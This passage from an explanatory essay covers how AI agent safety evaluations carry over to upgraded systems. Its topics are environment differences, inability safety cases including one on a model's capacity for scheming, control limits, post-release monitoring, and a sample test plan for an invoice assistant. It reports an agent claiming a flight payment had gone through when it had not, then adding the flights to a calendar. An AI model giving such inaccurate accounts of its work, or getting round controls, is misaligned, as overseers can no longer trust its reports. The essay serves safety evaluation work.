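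Model B met the largest share of safety criteria in both environments, so a company choosing the safest model would have made the same choice from either test. A company choosing the most accurate model might not have, because on Korea's tasks Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's environment (93.5%, against 86.4% for Model A), while Model A met the most in Korea's (90.2%, against 84.5% for Model B).

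The exercise can't show which difference between the environments caused the variation. Singapore also excluded 17 runs that hit a limit, whereas Korea had none. In Korea's environment, Model C never reached the steps covered by 19.1% of the safety criteria for Korea's tasks, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. Anyone who reuses a safety score should check how often the agent got far enough to do harm.

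### Enhancements that nobody has invented yet

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Upgrades are hardest to allow for when the safety case rests on an inability argument, which holds that the system couldn't cause a certain harm even without safeguards.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how this could work for cyberattacks. Developers identify the easiest ways in which a model could help an attacker, choose test tasks that represent them, and show that the model fails even with the best known tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. If c(w, e) is the capability of weights w with enhancement e, and T is the dangerous level, the tests can show that

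c(w, e) < T for every enhancement e that the testers tried

The argument holds only if this is true of every enhancement anyone will use while the model is available, including those that don't exist yet.

Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest setting T conservatively, but nobody knows how conservative it should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for its treatment of later enhancements and asked for more detail on how the developer ensured its buffer was wide enough. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with future ones, and that two models may succeed together where each fails alone. It suggests leaving a buffer or treating results as valid for a limited time. A time limit seems easier to defend because it doesn't require predicting the size of an unknown improvement,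 though an important improvement could still arrive before the limit.

Google DeepMind's inability safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro raised similar problems. The company argued that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) says it was unclear whether the argument covered only the language model or also its scaffold, memory and tools. The paper also points out that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities the model was said to lack. It recommends that such a safety case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

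The invoice company can avoid part of this problem by relying on control instead. If its bank refuses any transfer above £5,000 without a clerk's approval, the limit works however capable the assistant is, unless the assistant finds a way round it. For other risks, the company depends on the model's developer. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could build into their own, but that developers don't currently provide one.

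### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can catch failures that the tests missed. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers watch how people use a model, revise the safety case when new risks appear, and keep an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. They also identify two weaknesses: harm may happen faster than anyone can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how to update a safety case after release as a question for further research.

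Rare failures also take a long time to appear. If the assistant makes 100 payments a month and misdirects one in 1,000, the company will wait ten months on average for the first error. By then it may have upgraded the assistant again and would have to ask whether the monitoring results also apply to the new version.

The company shouldn't rely on the assistant's own reports, either. In the joint exercise, one agent said it could see that a flight payment had gone through when the browser still showed the payment form. It then added the flights to the user's calendar. Checking payments against the bank's records would catch this kind of error.

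### An illustrative plan for the invoice assistant

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important test cases and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the main documents change. The company could build on this by testing more when a change could do more harm. The plan below is only an illustration, and its numbers would depend on how much money is at stake.

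| Change | What the company reuses | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions | All earlier results | The fixed set |
| Removing a tool | Results for tasks that never needed the tool | The fixed set, and whether the assistant stops and asks when it needs the missing tool |
| Planning loop | Results that a paired sample confirms | About 1,900 invoices with both versions, to rule out a 2-point decline, and errors per invoice |
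| Persistent memory | Results from before the assistant had notes, as a baseline | The fixed set and refusals, repeated each month as notes build up |
| Fine-tuning or a new model | Test cases and scoring rules, but no results | Everything, including prompts that resemble the training records |
| Payment tool | Results for reading and matching invoices, if a sample confirms them | All payment behaviour, starting with 300 simulated payments |

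If a test is inconclusive, the company runs more cases or treats the old result as expired. If the assistant makes no errors in the 300 simulated payments, it can start making real ones, with a clerk approving each. The clerk's checks add to the evidence. The company can then let the assistant make payments without approval, starting with amounts the company could afford to lose and raising the limit gradually.
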